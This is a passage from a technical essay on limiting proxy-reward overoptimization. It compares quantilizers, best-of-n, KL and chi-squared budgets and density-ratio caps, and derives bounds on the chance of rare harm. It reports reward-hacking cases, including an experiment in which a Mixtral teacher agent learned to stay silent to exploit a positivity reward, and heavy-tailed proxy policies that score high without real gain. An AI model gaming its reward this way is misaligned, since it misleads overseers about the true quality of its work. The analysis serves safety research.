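The theorem covers expected total rewards and costs. Paternain and colleagues say only that they would not be surprised if it extended to limits on divergence. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) states a broader version for objectives and constraints that are concave in the occupation measure. The expected discounted KL divergence from a base policy is convex in that measure, so the broader version covers a limit on it.

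A limit on expected cost still permits high-cost runs. If the agent chooses between B and C once at the start, one run in three has a cost of 4, twice the budget. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies the theorem to rewards that fall more steeply below a chosen threshold, which gives bad outcomes more weight. This adjustment applies to the reward at each step, so it guards against very bad steps more directly than against high-cost runs.

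### Why the right weight can leave the policy open

Strong duality guarantees that the best penalized value equals the best constrained value, but a policy that maximizes the penalized objective may still violate the constraint. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain et al., 2021) gives a severe example with three locations. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at location 1 and at least a third at location 2, and otherwise as much as possible at location 0. From location 0 it must move to 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to 0.

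Choosing between the two permitted moves with equal probability solves the problem. A penalized agent, which receives one weight for time at location 1 and another for time at location 2, behaves differently. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at location 0. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays forever at the location with that weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy has the same score, so the weights don't determine which policy it chooses.

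Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often needs randomization. When it does, several policies must tie for optimal at the matching weight. Their algorithm addresses this by adjusting the weights while the agent acts, so the constraints hold on average over time even though no single policy along the way satisfies them.

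KL divergence avoids these ties because it is strictly convex: a mixture of two different policies has a smaller divergence than the average of theirs. With two equally likely outputs, picking the better one 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.082 nats, and picking it 90% of the time has 0.368. Mixing these policies equally picks it 80% of the time, with a divergence of 0.193 nats, below their average of 0.225. If two policies tied for the best penalized score, their mixture would score higher than either, so the tilted policy is the only maximizer. Expected cost is not strictly convex, since the expected cost of a mixture is exactly the average.

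Two different coefficients can't produce the same policy either, unless all rewards are equal, because they tilt D by different amounts. So as long as the KL budget isn't slack, each budget corresponds to one coefficient and each coefficient to one budget, unlike in the four-policy example, where a range of budgets shared a single weight and a single budget had a range of weights.

Adding a KL penalty can restore a one-to-one conversion between the cost coefficient λ and the cost budget. Suppose the base distribution picks each of the four policies a quarter of the time, and the designer maximizes reward minus λ times cost minus β times KL divergence, with β = 1. The expected cost then changes smoothly with λ, and only λ ≈ 2.15 gives an expected cost of 2. The expected reward is 5.77 instead of 6, partly because the agent now follows E about 2% of the time.

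### Price and quantity

A penalty coefficient fixes the penalty per nat and lets the divergence vary from task to task, while a budget fixes the divergence and lets the equivalent coefficient vary. Economists draw a similar distinction between a tax on pollution, which fixes its price, and a cap, which fixes its quantity. A designer who settles on 4.61 nats for a task with σ = 1 can apply either that budget or the equivalent coefficient, 0.33, to other tasks. If rewards are normal, the results are as follows.

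| σ on the new task | KL if β stays at 0.33 | Gain in reward | β if the budget stays at 4.61 nats | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 3.03 | 0.33 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 27.3 | 0.99 | 9.10 |

Neither a fixed budget nor a fixed coefficient is always safer. When rewards barely differ, the fixed budget lets the policy move 4.61 nats from D for very little benefit. When they vary widely, the fixed coefficient allows nine times the original divergence. That variation may come from errors in the proxy, in which case the fixed coefficient lets the policy move furthest from D where the proxy is least reliable.

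The same contrast holds for costs. Among the four policies, a weight of 3 selects B. On a task where every policy earns twice as much at the same cost, the same weight selects C, which raises the expected cost from 1 to 4. A budget of 1 selects B on both tasks.

With language models, the result also depends on whether the budget applies to each prompt or to the average over prompts. Mroueh constrains the average, which leads to a single coefficient for all prompts. Suppose half the prompts have σ = 1 and half have σ = 3, and the average budget is 2.5 nats. The shared coefficient is then 1, and the policy moves 0.5 nats on the first group and 4.5 nats on the second, for an average gain of 5. Giving every prompt its own budget of 2.5 nats requires coefficients of 0.45 and 1.34, respectively. This lowers the average gain to 4.47 but keeps every prompt within 2.5 nats.

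## Matching settings across methods, and which guarantees survive

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 corresponds to best-of-100 if the designer matches the largest density ratio, and to best-of-271 if they match the KL divergence. Both conversions are correct. The choice between them makes little difference to expected reward, but it greatly affects what the designer can promise about rare harm. Limiting the density ratio to 100 keeps the chance of harm in the running example at or below 0.01%, while the matching KL budget allows it to reach 38%.

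### Four ways to match a quantile size of 0.01

The simplest option is to match the largest density ratio, which is 1/q for the quantilizer and n for best-of-n, so q = 0.01 corresponds to n = 100. No value of β matches it when rewards are normally distributed, because the tilted policy's density ratio has no maximum.

To match the KL divergence of 4.61 nats, solve ln n − (n−1)/n = ln(1/q). For large n the left side is about ln n − 1, so n is about e/q, or 272. The exact solution is 271. For the tilt, the formula from the previous section gives β = σ/√(2 × 4.61), or 0.33σ.

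The chi-squared divergence is the average of (ρ − 1)² under D. For the quantilizer with q = 0.01, it is 1/q − 1 = 99. Best-of-n reaches 99 at about n = 200. For a tilt with normal rewards, the average of ρ² under D is exp(σ²/β²). Setting this to 100, which is the divergence plus 1, gives β = σ/√(ln 100), or about 0.47σ.

Matching expected reward requires knowing the whole reward distribution, even to choose n. If rewards are normal, the quantilizer raises expected reward by 2.67σ, and matching that gain takes n = 157 or β = 0.38σ.

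The last column of the table gives the chance of harm when the harmful actions are the top-scoring millionth of D.

| Policy | Matched on | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | Gain in expected reward | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | | 4.61 | 100 | 2.67σ | 0.010% |
| Best-of-100 | density ratio | 3.62 | 100 | 2.51σ | 0.010% |
| Best-of-157 | reward | 4.06 | 157 | 2.67σ | 0.016% |
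| Best-of-200 | chi-squared | 4.30 | 200 | 2.75σ | 0.020% |
| Best-of-271 | KL | 4.61 | 271 | 2.85σ | 0.027% |
| Tilt, β = 0.47σ | chi-squared | 2.30 | no limit | 2.15σ | 0.46% |
| Tilt, β = 0.38σ | reward | 3.55 | no limit | 2.67σ | 1.8% |
| Tilt, β = 0.33σ | KL | 4.61 | no limit | 3.03σ | 4.3% |

Three of these policies gain 2.67σ. Of the three, the tilt has the lowest KL divergence and the quantilizer the highest. The order reverses for the chance of harm, which is about 180 times as high under the tilt as under the quantilizer.

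For small quantile sizes q, the matching n is 1/q, 2/q or e/q, depending on which quantity is held fixed.

| q | n, same density ratio | n, same chi-squared | n, same KL | β, same chi-squared | β, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 19 | 26 | 0.66σ | 0.47σ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 271 | 0.47σ | 0.33σ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,717 | 0.38σ | 0.27σ |

The columns for n require only that rewards be continuous, while those for β also require them to be normal. When a few outputs carry much of the base probability, the correction by Beirami and colleagues implies that best-of-271 uses less than 4.61 nats. In that case, there may be no n that reaches 4.61 nats.

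Mroueh compares a KL budget of Δ with best-of-n at n = exp(Δ), so a budget of 4.61 nats corresponds to best-of-100. For bounded rewards, the paper gives an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two resulting policies, and this limit shrinks to zero as Δ grows. But at 4.61 nats the limit exceeds 300 nats whatever the rewards are, so it doesn't show that the policies are close at practical settings.

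### Two measures from finance

Financial risk managers study the same tails, but for losses instead of rewards. The value at risk at the 99% level is the loss that only 1% of outcomes exceed, and the conditional value at risk is the average loss within that worst 1%. When applied to rewards, the first is the quantilizer's threshold (2.33σ in the running example) and the second is its expected reward (2.67σ).

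Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for conditional value at risk is the minimum over all numbers t of

t + E_D[max(r − t, 0)] / q.

The quantilizer's threshold is a value of t that gives the minimum. The formula still holds when many actions tie at the threshold, because those actions add nothing to the average excess.

Ahmadi-Javid later introduced the entropic value at risk, which is the minimum over positive β of

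β ln E_D[exp(r/β)] + β ln(1/q).

This is the dual function from the previous section with a budget of ln(1/q). So the entropic value at risk is the best expected reward within that KL budget, or 3.03σ for the running example.

The entropic measure is always at least as large as the other. The quantilizer's KL divergence is at most ln(1/q), so the quantilizer is within the budget, and the best policy within the budget earns at least as much as the quantilizer.

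The formulas give the same result without mentioning policies. For any number x and any positive β, max(x, 0) is at most β · exp(x/β − 1). Setting x = r − t, averaging over D and dividing by q gives

t + E_D[max(r − t, 0)] / q ≤ t + (βZ/(eq)) · exp(−t/β), where Z = E_D[exp(r/β)].

For every t, the left side is at least the conditional value at risk. Choosing t = β ln(Z/q) − β turns the right side into β ln(Z/q), which is the entropic formula before minimizing over β.

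The two measures agree when at least a fraction q of D shares the top reward. For example, if 30% of outputs pass a test and q is at most 0.3, both equal the reward for passing. With normally distributed rewards, they are 1.75σ and 2.15σ at q = 0.1, and 3.37σ and 3.72σ at q = 0.001.

Both measures also apply to costs. The conditional value at risk of a cost under D is the highest expected cost of any policy whose density ratios relative to D are at most 1/q. The entropic value at risk is the highest expected cost of any policy whose KL divergence from D is at most ln(1/q). If the cost is 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise, each measure is the highest probability of harm under its constraint.

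### Three bounds on the chance of harm

Let p be the base probability of a harmful action, one in a million, and let P be its probability under the new policy. Suppose the designer knows only that the new policy satisfies one of the quantilizer's three limits: a density ratio of at most 100, a chi-squared divergence of at most 99, or a KL divergence of at most 4.61 nats.

The density-ratio limit gives P ≤ 100p, which is 0.01%.

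For the divergences, group all actions into "harmful" and "harmless". Grouping can't increase either divergence, so any policy within the limit also satisfies it for the two groups. The chi-squared divergence between the groups is

(P − p)²/p + (P − p)²/(1 − p) = (P − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

Setting this to 99 gives P = p + √(99p(1 − p)), which is just under 1%.

The KL divergence between the groups is

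P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

At P = 0.38 the divergence is 4.59 nats, slightly under the budget, and at P = 0.39 it is 4.72 nats, so the worst case is about 38%. We can also bound P without solving the equation. The divergence is at least P ln(1/p) − ln 2, so P is at most (ln 100 + ln 2)/ln(1,000,000), or 38.3%.

These are the worst cases over all policies within each limit. The 0.01-quantilizer satisfies all three limits, and its chance of harm never exceeds 0.01%. A policy reaches the 38% worst case by taking harmful actions 38% of the time and otherwise copying D. Its density ratio on those actions is about 380,000.

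Optimizing the proxy produces that policy only if the proxy reward is higher for harmful actions and depends on nothing else. The next table therefore adds the policy that maximizes normally distributed rewards within each limit. Harmful actions again make up the top millionth.

| Limit | Highest possible gain in reward | Chance of harm at that gain | Chance of harm in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
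| Density ratio at most 100 | 2.67σ | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared at most 99 | 2.75σ | 0.04% | 1% |
| KL at most 4.61 nats | 3.03σ | 4.3% | 38% |

Moving from the density-ratio limit to the KL limit raises the best reward by 14% and multiplies the worst-case chance of harm by about 3,800. For a designer mainly concerned with rare harm, that gain is very small compared with the added risk.

The bounds also respond differently when the harmful actions become rarer under D.

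| Base probability of harm | Density ratio at most 100 | Chi-squared at most 99 | KL at most 4.61 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

Making the base distribution a thousand times safer makes the density-ratio bound a thousand times smaller. The chi-squared bound falls roughly with the square root of p, and the KL bound barely falls, since it depends on the logarithm of p. If the only guarantee comes from a KL budget of this size, making the base model safer therefore does little to strengthen that guarantee.

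This also explains why the quantilizer's guarantee for an unknown cost doesn't carry over to the other limits. Carey's bound of k/q, for an omitted cost that averages at most k under D, depends only on the density-ratio limit, so it also holds for best-of-100. A harm of size 1 with probability one in a million and a harm of size 1,000 with probability one in a billion have the same average cost under D, and both have a worst case of 0.0001 under the density-ratio limit. Under the KL limit, their worst cases are 0.38 and about 250. Making the harm rarer and larger at the same average cost raises the KL worst case indefinitely, so knowing k gives no bound there.

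A designer could instead tighten the divergence limits until they guarantee 0.01%. That takes a chi-squared divergence of 0.0098 or a KL budget of 0.00036 nats. With normal rewards, the largest possible gains are then 0.10σ and 0.03σ, compared with 2.67σ under the density-ratio limit.

Total variation distance is a weaker constraint than KL. The 0.01-quantilizer has a total variation distance of 0.99 from D, and a policy within that distance can take harmful actions 99% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) proves that when total variation is the only limit, an optimizing policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if D is perfectly trustworthy.

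### Coverage and the average squared error

The density-ratio limit gives the smallest bound on harm, but using it well requires knowing the proxy's average error. Designers more often know the average *squared* error, because training a reward model on samples from D usually reduces a similar quantity. Chi-squared divergence is the natural choice when the squared error is what they know.

Let e(a) be the size of the proxy's error on action a. The coverage coefficient C of a policy is its average density ratio, E_π[ρ], which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

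E_π[e] ≤ √(C · E_D[e²]).

For the 0.01-quantilizer, C is 100. If the proxy is wrong by 1 on one action in a million and exact elsewhere, the average squared error is 1/1,000,000, and the bound is √(100/1,000,000), or 1%. This matches the chi-squared harm bound to within rounding.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this inequality to argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. They define the chi-squared divergence with an extra factor of one half, so the quantilizer's value is 49.5 in their notation, but C is 100 either way. Penalizing their version with coefficient β leads to the density ratio

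ρ(a) = max(0, (r(a) − λ)/β),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The ratio grows linearly with reward, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If rewards have range R, the ratio is at most 1 + R/β. Suppose this cap is 100 and the designer mistakenly divides β by 3. The cap rises to 298, whereas with a KL penalty the same mistake would raise a cap of 100 to a million.

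The method in the 2024 paper combines both penalties. It changes one line of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. With N preference pairs, the bound on the trained model's shortfall relative to any other policy is proportional to √(C/N), where C is the coverage coefficient of that other policy. The trained model can therefore perform nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. A KL penalty alone has no such guarantee in general, and the paper gives an example where it does badly whatever its coefficient.

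The bound is more useful for comparing methods than for setting β. It contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for a reward range of 5. According to the paper, this factor comes from the standard model of human preferences and appears in all earlier work too.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same analysis to best-of-n. Write ε² for the proxy's average squared error under D, and suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Up to constants, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of a policy with coverage C by at most

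C · ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good output, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the proxy badly overrates. For ε = 0.001 and a small C, the two balance near n = 100, with a shortfall of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper proves that for some problems no n does better than this, while the best possible method has a shortfall of about 0.001.

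Best-of-n does much better against policies with a limited density ratio. For the quantilizer, the largest ratio and the coverage are both 100, so the first term shrinks exponentially in n. With n of a few hundred, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate. It does poorly against policies whose average ratio is small but whose largest ratio is very large, as is often true of Boltzmann tilts.

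The alternative in the 2025 paper samples from the chi-squared policy directly. It draws n outputs to estimate λ, then goes through new draws and accepts each with probability proportional to its density ratio. β sets the strength of optimization, and a larger n only makes the sampling more accurate. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's did not fall. However, the ideal β depends on C and ε, which a designer seldom knows.

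### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso construct a policy for such rewards with arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence. They raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above a threshold t to c/t, and scale down the probabilities of the rest.

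Suppose the probability under D of a reward above t is 1/t² for t ≥ 1. The average reward is then 2, and the average among rewards above t is 2t. With c = 10, the construction gives the following:

| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability | Gain in expected reward | KL (nats) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.082 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 | 10,000,000 |

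The gain stays at 20 while the KL divergence falls by a factor of more than 500. If the extreme rewards are errors, the new policy behaves almost exactly like D and is no more useful, but its measured reward is eleven times as high.

The trick is immediately visible in the density ratio. If the ratio is capped at 100, the best policy is the quantilizer, which samples from rewards above 10 and gets an average reward of 20. In finance terms, the conditional value at risk is 20 and the entropic value at risk is infinite.

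However, limiting the density ratio does not make a heavy-tailed proxy useful. Another theorem in the same work covers selecting outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to its base level as the threshold rises. Making q very small then weakens the quantilizer's safety guarantee for no benefit.

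The tests for heavy tails used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for the smaller model on random text and for the larger one on text from a language model. The distribution for the larger model on random text was ambiguous. There was also a search for strings of text with unusually high rewards. The best string it found was so improbable under D that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. A more powerful search might find worse strings, and these models are small by current standards.

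Light-tailed error is not sufficient either. The corresponding positive theorem, that true value grows without limit as β falls, requires the error to be both light-tailed and independent of true value. The paper gives an example without independence. True value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The proxy's error is normally distributed with standard deviation 2 when true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every true value. The highest proxy scores come almost entirely from outputs with true values between −1 and 1, so selecting for them stops improving true value. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs with true values near 1 need a smaller error to reach a given score. The example still works with this correction, since true value stops rising either way.

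### What light tails and bounded rewards restore

Even without independence, light tails limit how much a KL budget can lose. The starting point is Mroueh's square-root bound from the previous section, which has a short proof. Suppose a quantity X has mean m under D and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, in the sense that

ln E_D[exp(X/β)] ≤ m/β + s²/(2β²) for every β.

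The maximum of the KL-penalized objective is β ln E_D[exp(X/β)], so every policy satisfies

E_π[X] ≤ β · KL + m + s²/(2β).

Choosing β = s/√(2 · KL) makes the right side as small as possible:

E_π[X] − m ≤ s · √(2 · KL).

Mroueh notes that when X is the reward, a better training algorithm cannot exceed this limit. For somewhat heavier tails, the bound has an extra term, c · KL, where c measures how heavy the tails are. For exponentially distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, c = σ. At a KL of 4.61 nats, this gives a bound of 7.64σ, while the best achievable gain is 6.64σ.

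For safety, the error is the more useful quantity to substitute for X. If the proxy's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2σ, then at 4.61 nats the proxy overstates the improvement by at most 0.61σ. The tilted policy gains 3.03σ on the proxy, so its true gain is at least 2.43σ. This bound holds however the error depends on the true value, but it is useless when the errors spread as widely as the rewards, because the possible overstatement is then as large as the gain.

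A bounded error with range R always meets the condition with s = R/2, so its average can shift by at most R√(KL/2). This bound is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats, but 1.5 times the range at 4.61 nats, where it is uninformative because the average can never shift by more than the range.

For rare harm, the standard deviation can be much smaller than the s that the tail condition requires. A cost of 1 on one action in a million has a standard deviation of 0.001 under D. Using that as s would give a worst case of 0.3%, which is far too low. The smallest s that satisfies the tail condition is 0.19, which gives a bound of 58%, weaker than the exact figure of 38%. KL budgets with light-tailed errors therefore protect against many moderate errors much better than against a few catastrophic ones.

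If the *reward* is bounded, a large enough penalty coefficient caps the density ratio at 1/q, as shown earlier, which restores the 0.01% bound. A fixed KL budget doesn't cap the ratio, even with a bounded reward. For example, if the proxy gives harmful actions a reward of 1 and all other actions 0, the best policy within 4.61 nats has β = 0.075 and reaches the full 38%.

Clipping rewards to a fixed range is also a problem when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent. If its designer clips profits and losses, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

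### When the base distribution is a learned imitation

All these bounds are relative to D. With language models, D is usually a model trained to predict human text, while the trusted policy is the behaviour of the people who wrote it. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose people never take a certain action and the model takes it 0.1% of the time. The divergence of the people from the model, which training makes small, is then 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

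In the running example, suppose the true human rate of harm is one in a million and the model's rate is one in ten thousand. The quantilizer's worst case rises from 0.01% to 1%, and the KL budget's from 38% to 57%.

Their main theorem shows that an idealized imitator, which averages over all computable predictors and gives shorter programs more weight, is especially bad at ruling out simple behaviour in new situations. For each predictor, there is a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximizing reward. Because no past data can distinguish the two, a variant whose switch takes B extra bits of program to describe keeps at least 2^(−B) of the original's weight. A policy that makes this switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most B bits from the imitator.

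The same argument implies that the switching policy's density ratio relative to the imitator is at most 2^B, so replacing the KL budget with a density-ratio limit doesn't solve this problem. A limit of 100 rules out the construction only if the switch takes more than 6.64 bits to describe.

Nobody can run the idealized imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for the positivity of the student's replies. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, because Mixtral readily continues a pattern once it starts. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

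GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour while within 10 nats of the model. This conclusion relies on a guess about the data, and the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general.

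Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every predictor still plausible given the data and assigns each action the *lowest* probability any of them gives. If the true human policy is among those predictors, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from people, so a KL budget measured from the imitator also limits divergence from people. The same reasoning applies to density ratios, and therefore to the 0.01% bound.

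The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the plausible predictors disagree completely, it always asks. Cohen and colleagues prove that these requests become rare over time, but they know of no practical way to compute the imitator. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could leave out the predictor that matters.

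## Units: reward scale, reward transformations and number of steps

Engineers often rescale or retrain a reward model after someone has chosen the quantile size q, sample count n, KL budget Δ or KL coefficient β. If they multiply every reward by ten, the same q, n or Δ still gives the same policy, but the same β gives a much less constrained one. If they stretch the rewards unevenly while keeping their order, only q and n still give the same policy. The number of decisions in an episode also matters, because density-ratio caps multiply across steps.

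### Three changes to the reward

Adding a constant b to every reward changes none of the policies. The actions keep their order, so the quantilizer and best-of-n make the same choices. Every policy's expected reward rises by b, so the best policy within a KL budget is still the best. In the Boltzmann tilt, the extra factor exp(b/β) appears in both the numerator and Z, so it cancels. The constant can differ between prompts, which is convenient because a reward model trained on comparisons between replies to the same prompt has no natural zero.

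Multiplying every reward by a positive number a also preserves the order, so q and n give the same policies. So does Δ, because every expected reward is multiplied by a and the set of policies within the budget doesn't depend on rewards. Keeping β fixed, however, changes the policy to one proportional to D · exp(ar/β), which the old rewards would give at β/a. Replacing β with aβ restores the original policy. Because β is in reward per nat, a designer who switches from dollars to cents has to multiply it by 100. With normal rewards the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so leaving β unchanged multiplies the divergence by a². At σ = 1 and β = 1, making rewards ten times as large raises the divergence from 0.5 nats to 50.

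When a KL budget applies to the average over prompts, rescaling the rewards leaves the resulting policy unchanged only if every prompt's rewards change by the same factor. In the earlier example with an average budget of 2.5 nats, dividing the rewards of the σ = 3 prompts by 3 would make the policy move 2.5 nats on every prompt, instead of 4.5 on those prompts and 0.5 on the others.

Suppose we replace each reward r with g(r), where g is any strictly increasing function. An action scores above the threshold t under the old rewards exactly when it scores above g(t) under the new ones, and ties remain ties, so the quantilizer keeps the same actions with the same partial weight. Best-of-n keeps the same draw because the highest-scoring draw is still the highest. The exact formula F^n − G^n from Beirami and colleagues depends only on the probabilities of scoring lower or no higher, which g does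 not change.

Replacing r with a nonlinear g(r) changes both KL policies, with a few exceptions. Tilting by g(r) at coefficient β′ gives the same policy as tilting by r at β only if g(r)/β′ − r/β is the same for every reward that D can produce, which makes g a straight line on those rewards. If g is nonlinear there, no choice of β′ restores the policy. The best policies within a KL budget are also tilts, so the same argument applies to Δ unless the budget is zero or slack. A zero budget always gives D, and a slack budget gives D restricted to the top-scoring actions, whatever their scores. Pass/fail rewards are also an exception because they take only two values, so any increasing change to them is just a shift and a rescaling.

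| Change to the reward | q | n | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | same policy | same policy | same policy | same policy |
| Multiply by a > 0 | same policy | same policy | same policy | different, but aβ restores it |
| Strictly increasing and nonlinear | same policy | same policy | different | different, and no β restores it |

Clipping rewards creates ties, so it is not a strictly increasing transformation. Clipping the running example's rewards at 2σ above the mean makes the top 2.3% of actions tie. A 0.01-quantilizer that shares weight among tied actions then samples from the whole 2.3%, and its largest density ratio is 44 instead of 100.

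Changing the training objective can also amount to transforming the reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies max@k, an objective that scores a model by the best of k replies. With a KL penalty, max@k has the same optimal policy as ordinary training on a transformed reward with the same β. The slope of the transformation at a given reward is k · F^(k−1), where F is the probability that the optimal policy scores no higher than that reward. With k = 4, a small difference in reward counts eight times as much at the top of that policy's range as at its median. Two training runs can therefore report the same β and the same reward model but have quite different optimal policies.

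### Budgets instead of weights

A robot that has to finish a task while saving energy has two rewards in different units. Designers usually add them together with weights. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) instead give each objective its own KL budget, which limits how far that objective can move the policy in one update. Their method finds the best policy for each objective within its budget, then fits a single policy to all of them. An objective with a larger budget has more influence. They argue that a designer can narrow down the reasonable budgets from preferences alone, but must also know the scale of each reward to choose weights.

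In one of their tests, which had three actions and two objectives, weights and budgets led to similar policies until the first objective's rewards were multiplied by 20. The weighted agents then chose the best action for the first objective, even when the weights were supposed to favour the second. The agents with budgets didn't change, because the coefficient that matches each budget is found by minimizing the dual function, so the first objective's coefficient also rose by a factor of 20. In a simulated running task, weighted agents stopped earning high task reward when the energy penalty was made ten times as large, but agents with budgets still earned it.

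This is good evidence that budgets are easier to set when reward scales are arbitrary. But the budgets limit only the distance from the current policy at each update, so they control the relative influence of the objectives, not the total distance from a fixed base distribution. They also protect only against rescaling, so a nonlinear change to one objective would still change the result.

### Exponentiating a normal reward

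In the running example, with σ = 1 and a mean of zero, replacing each reward r with exp(r) leaves the order of the actions unchanged. The 0.01-quantilizer therefore samples the same actions with the same probabilities, although its threshold rises from 2.33 to 10.3 and its expected reward from 2.67 to about 15.

The KL-penalized objective no longer has a maximum. Its normalizing constant is the average of exp(exp(z)/β) over a standard normal variable z, so it is proportional to the integral of

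exp( exp(z)/β − z²/2 ).

For any β, exp(z)/β eventually overtakes z²/2, and the integral is infinite.

We can see the same thing with a policy that copies D except that, one time in a thousand, it chooses an action above some height z.

| Height z | Base probability above z | KL (nats) | New reward at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.045 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.196 | 490 million |

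At β = 1,000, the second policy incurs a penalty of 196 and gains at least 485,000 in expected reward. With a larger β, the policy just has to go further up the tail before the gain exceeds the penalty. A hard KL budget doesn't help, since Hu and Hong's result implies that the best expected reward within any positive budget is infinite.

The exponentiated reward is heavy-tailed, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds that KL penalties fail in this case. Exponentiating changes the scale of the scores but not the actions or their ranking. Evidence that a reward model's errors are light-tailed therefore applies only to the scale on which researchers measured them.

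### What ranks leave out

Such changes don't affect quantilizers or best-of-n, because neither uses the size of the gaps between rewards. The size of these gaps sometimes matters. Suppose a coding assistant chooses a way to speed up a slow program, and the reward is the number of hours saved. Under D, 90% of attempts save nothing, 9% save one hour and 1% save 40 hours.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses the fix that saves 40 hours one time in ten and saves 4.9 hours on average. It would use that fix just as often if the fix saved only 61 minutes. Under a KL budget of 2.30 nats, which equals the quantilizer's divergence, the best policy depends on how much the fix saves. It uses the 40-hour fix 64% of the time and saves about 26 hours on average, but it would use a 61-minute fix only 12% of the time.

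The KL budget is better in this comparison only if the 40 hours are real. If they are a measurement error, the KL budget has made the bad fix 64 times as likely as it is under D, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer.

By the exchange argument, no policy with a density ratio of at most 10 saves more than the quantilizer, whatever the size of the gap. The gap therefore doesn't affect which policy is best for a fixed cap, but it does matter for choosing the cap. A designer who trusts the figure of 40 hours might accept q = 0.01, which always picks that fix, while a designer facing a gain of one minute probably wouldn't.

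### Using the rank as the reward

Replacing each reward with its rank u under the base distribution also makes the effect of a KL penalty independent of the sizes of the gaps between the original rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that these ranks preserve the order of the rewards, stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the original reward, and are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, provided the rewards are continuous.

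Since ranks have no units, β becomes a pure number. The normalizing constant no longer depends on the reward distribution either:

Z = ∫ exp(u/β) du from 0 to 1 = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The density ratio at rank u is exp(u/β)/Z. It is highest at u = 1, where it equals 1/(β(1 − exp(−1/β))). For β of 0.1 or less this is almost exactly 1/β. The expected rank is then about 1 − β, and ln Z is about 1/β + ln β, so

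KL ≈ (1 − β)/β − 1/β − ln β = ln(1/β) − 1.

Best-of-n has nearly the same divergence when n is close to 1/β. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, suggest n = 1/β + 1, the relation that makes best-of-n a tilt by the logarithm of the rank.

| β, applied to ranks | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | KL of best-of-n, n = 1/β + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
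| 0.1 | 10 | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.61 | 3.63 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.91 |

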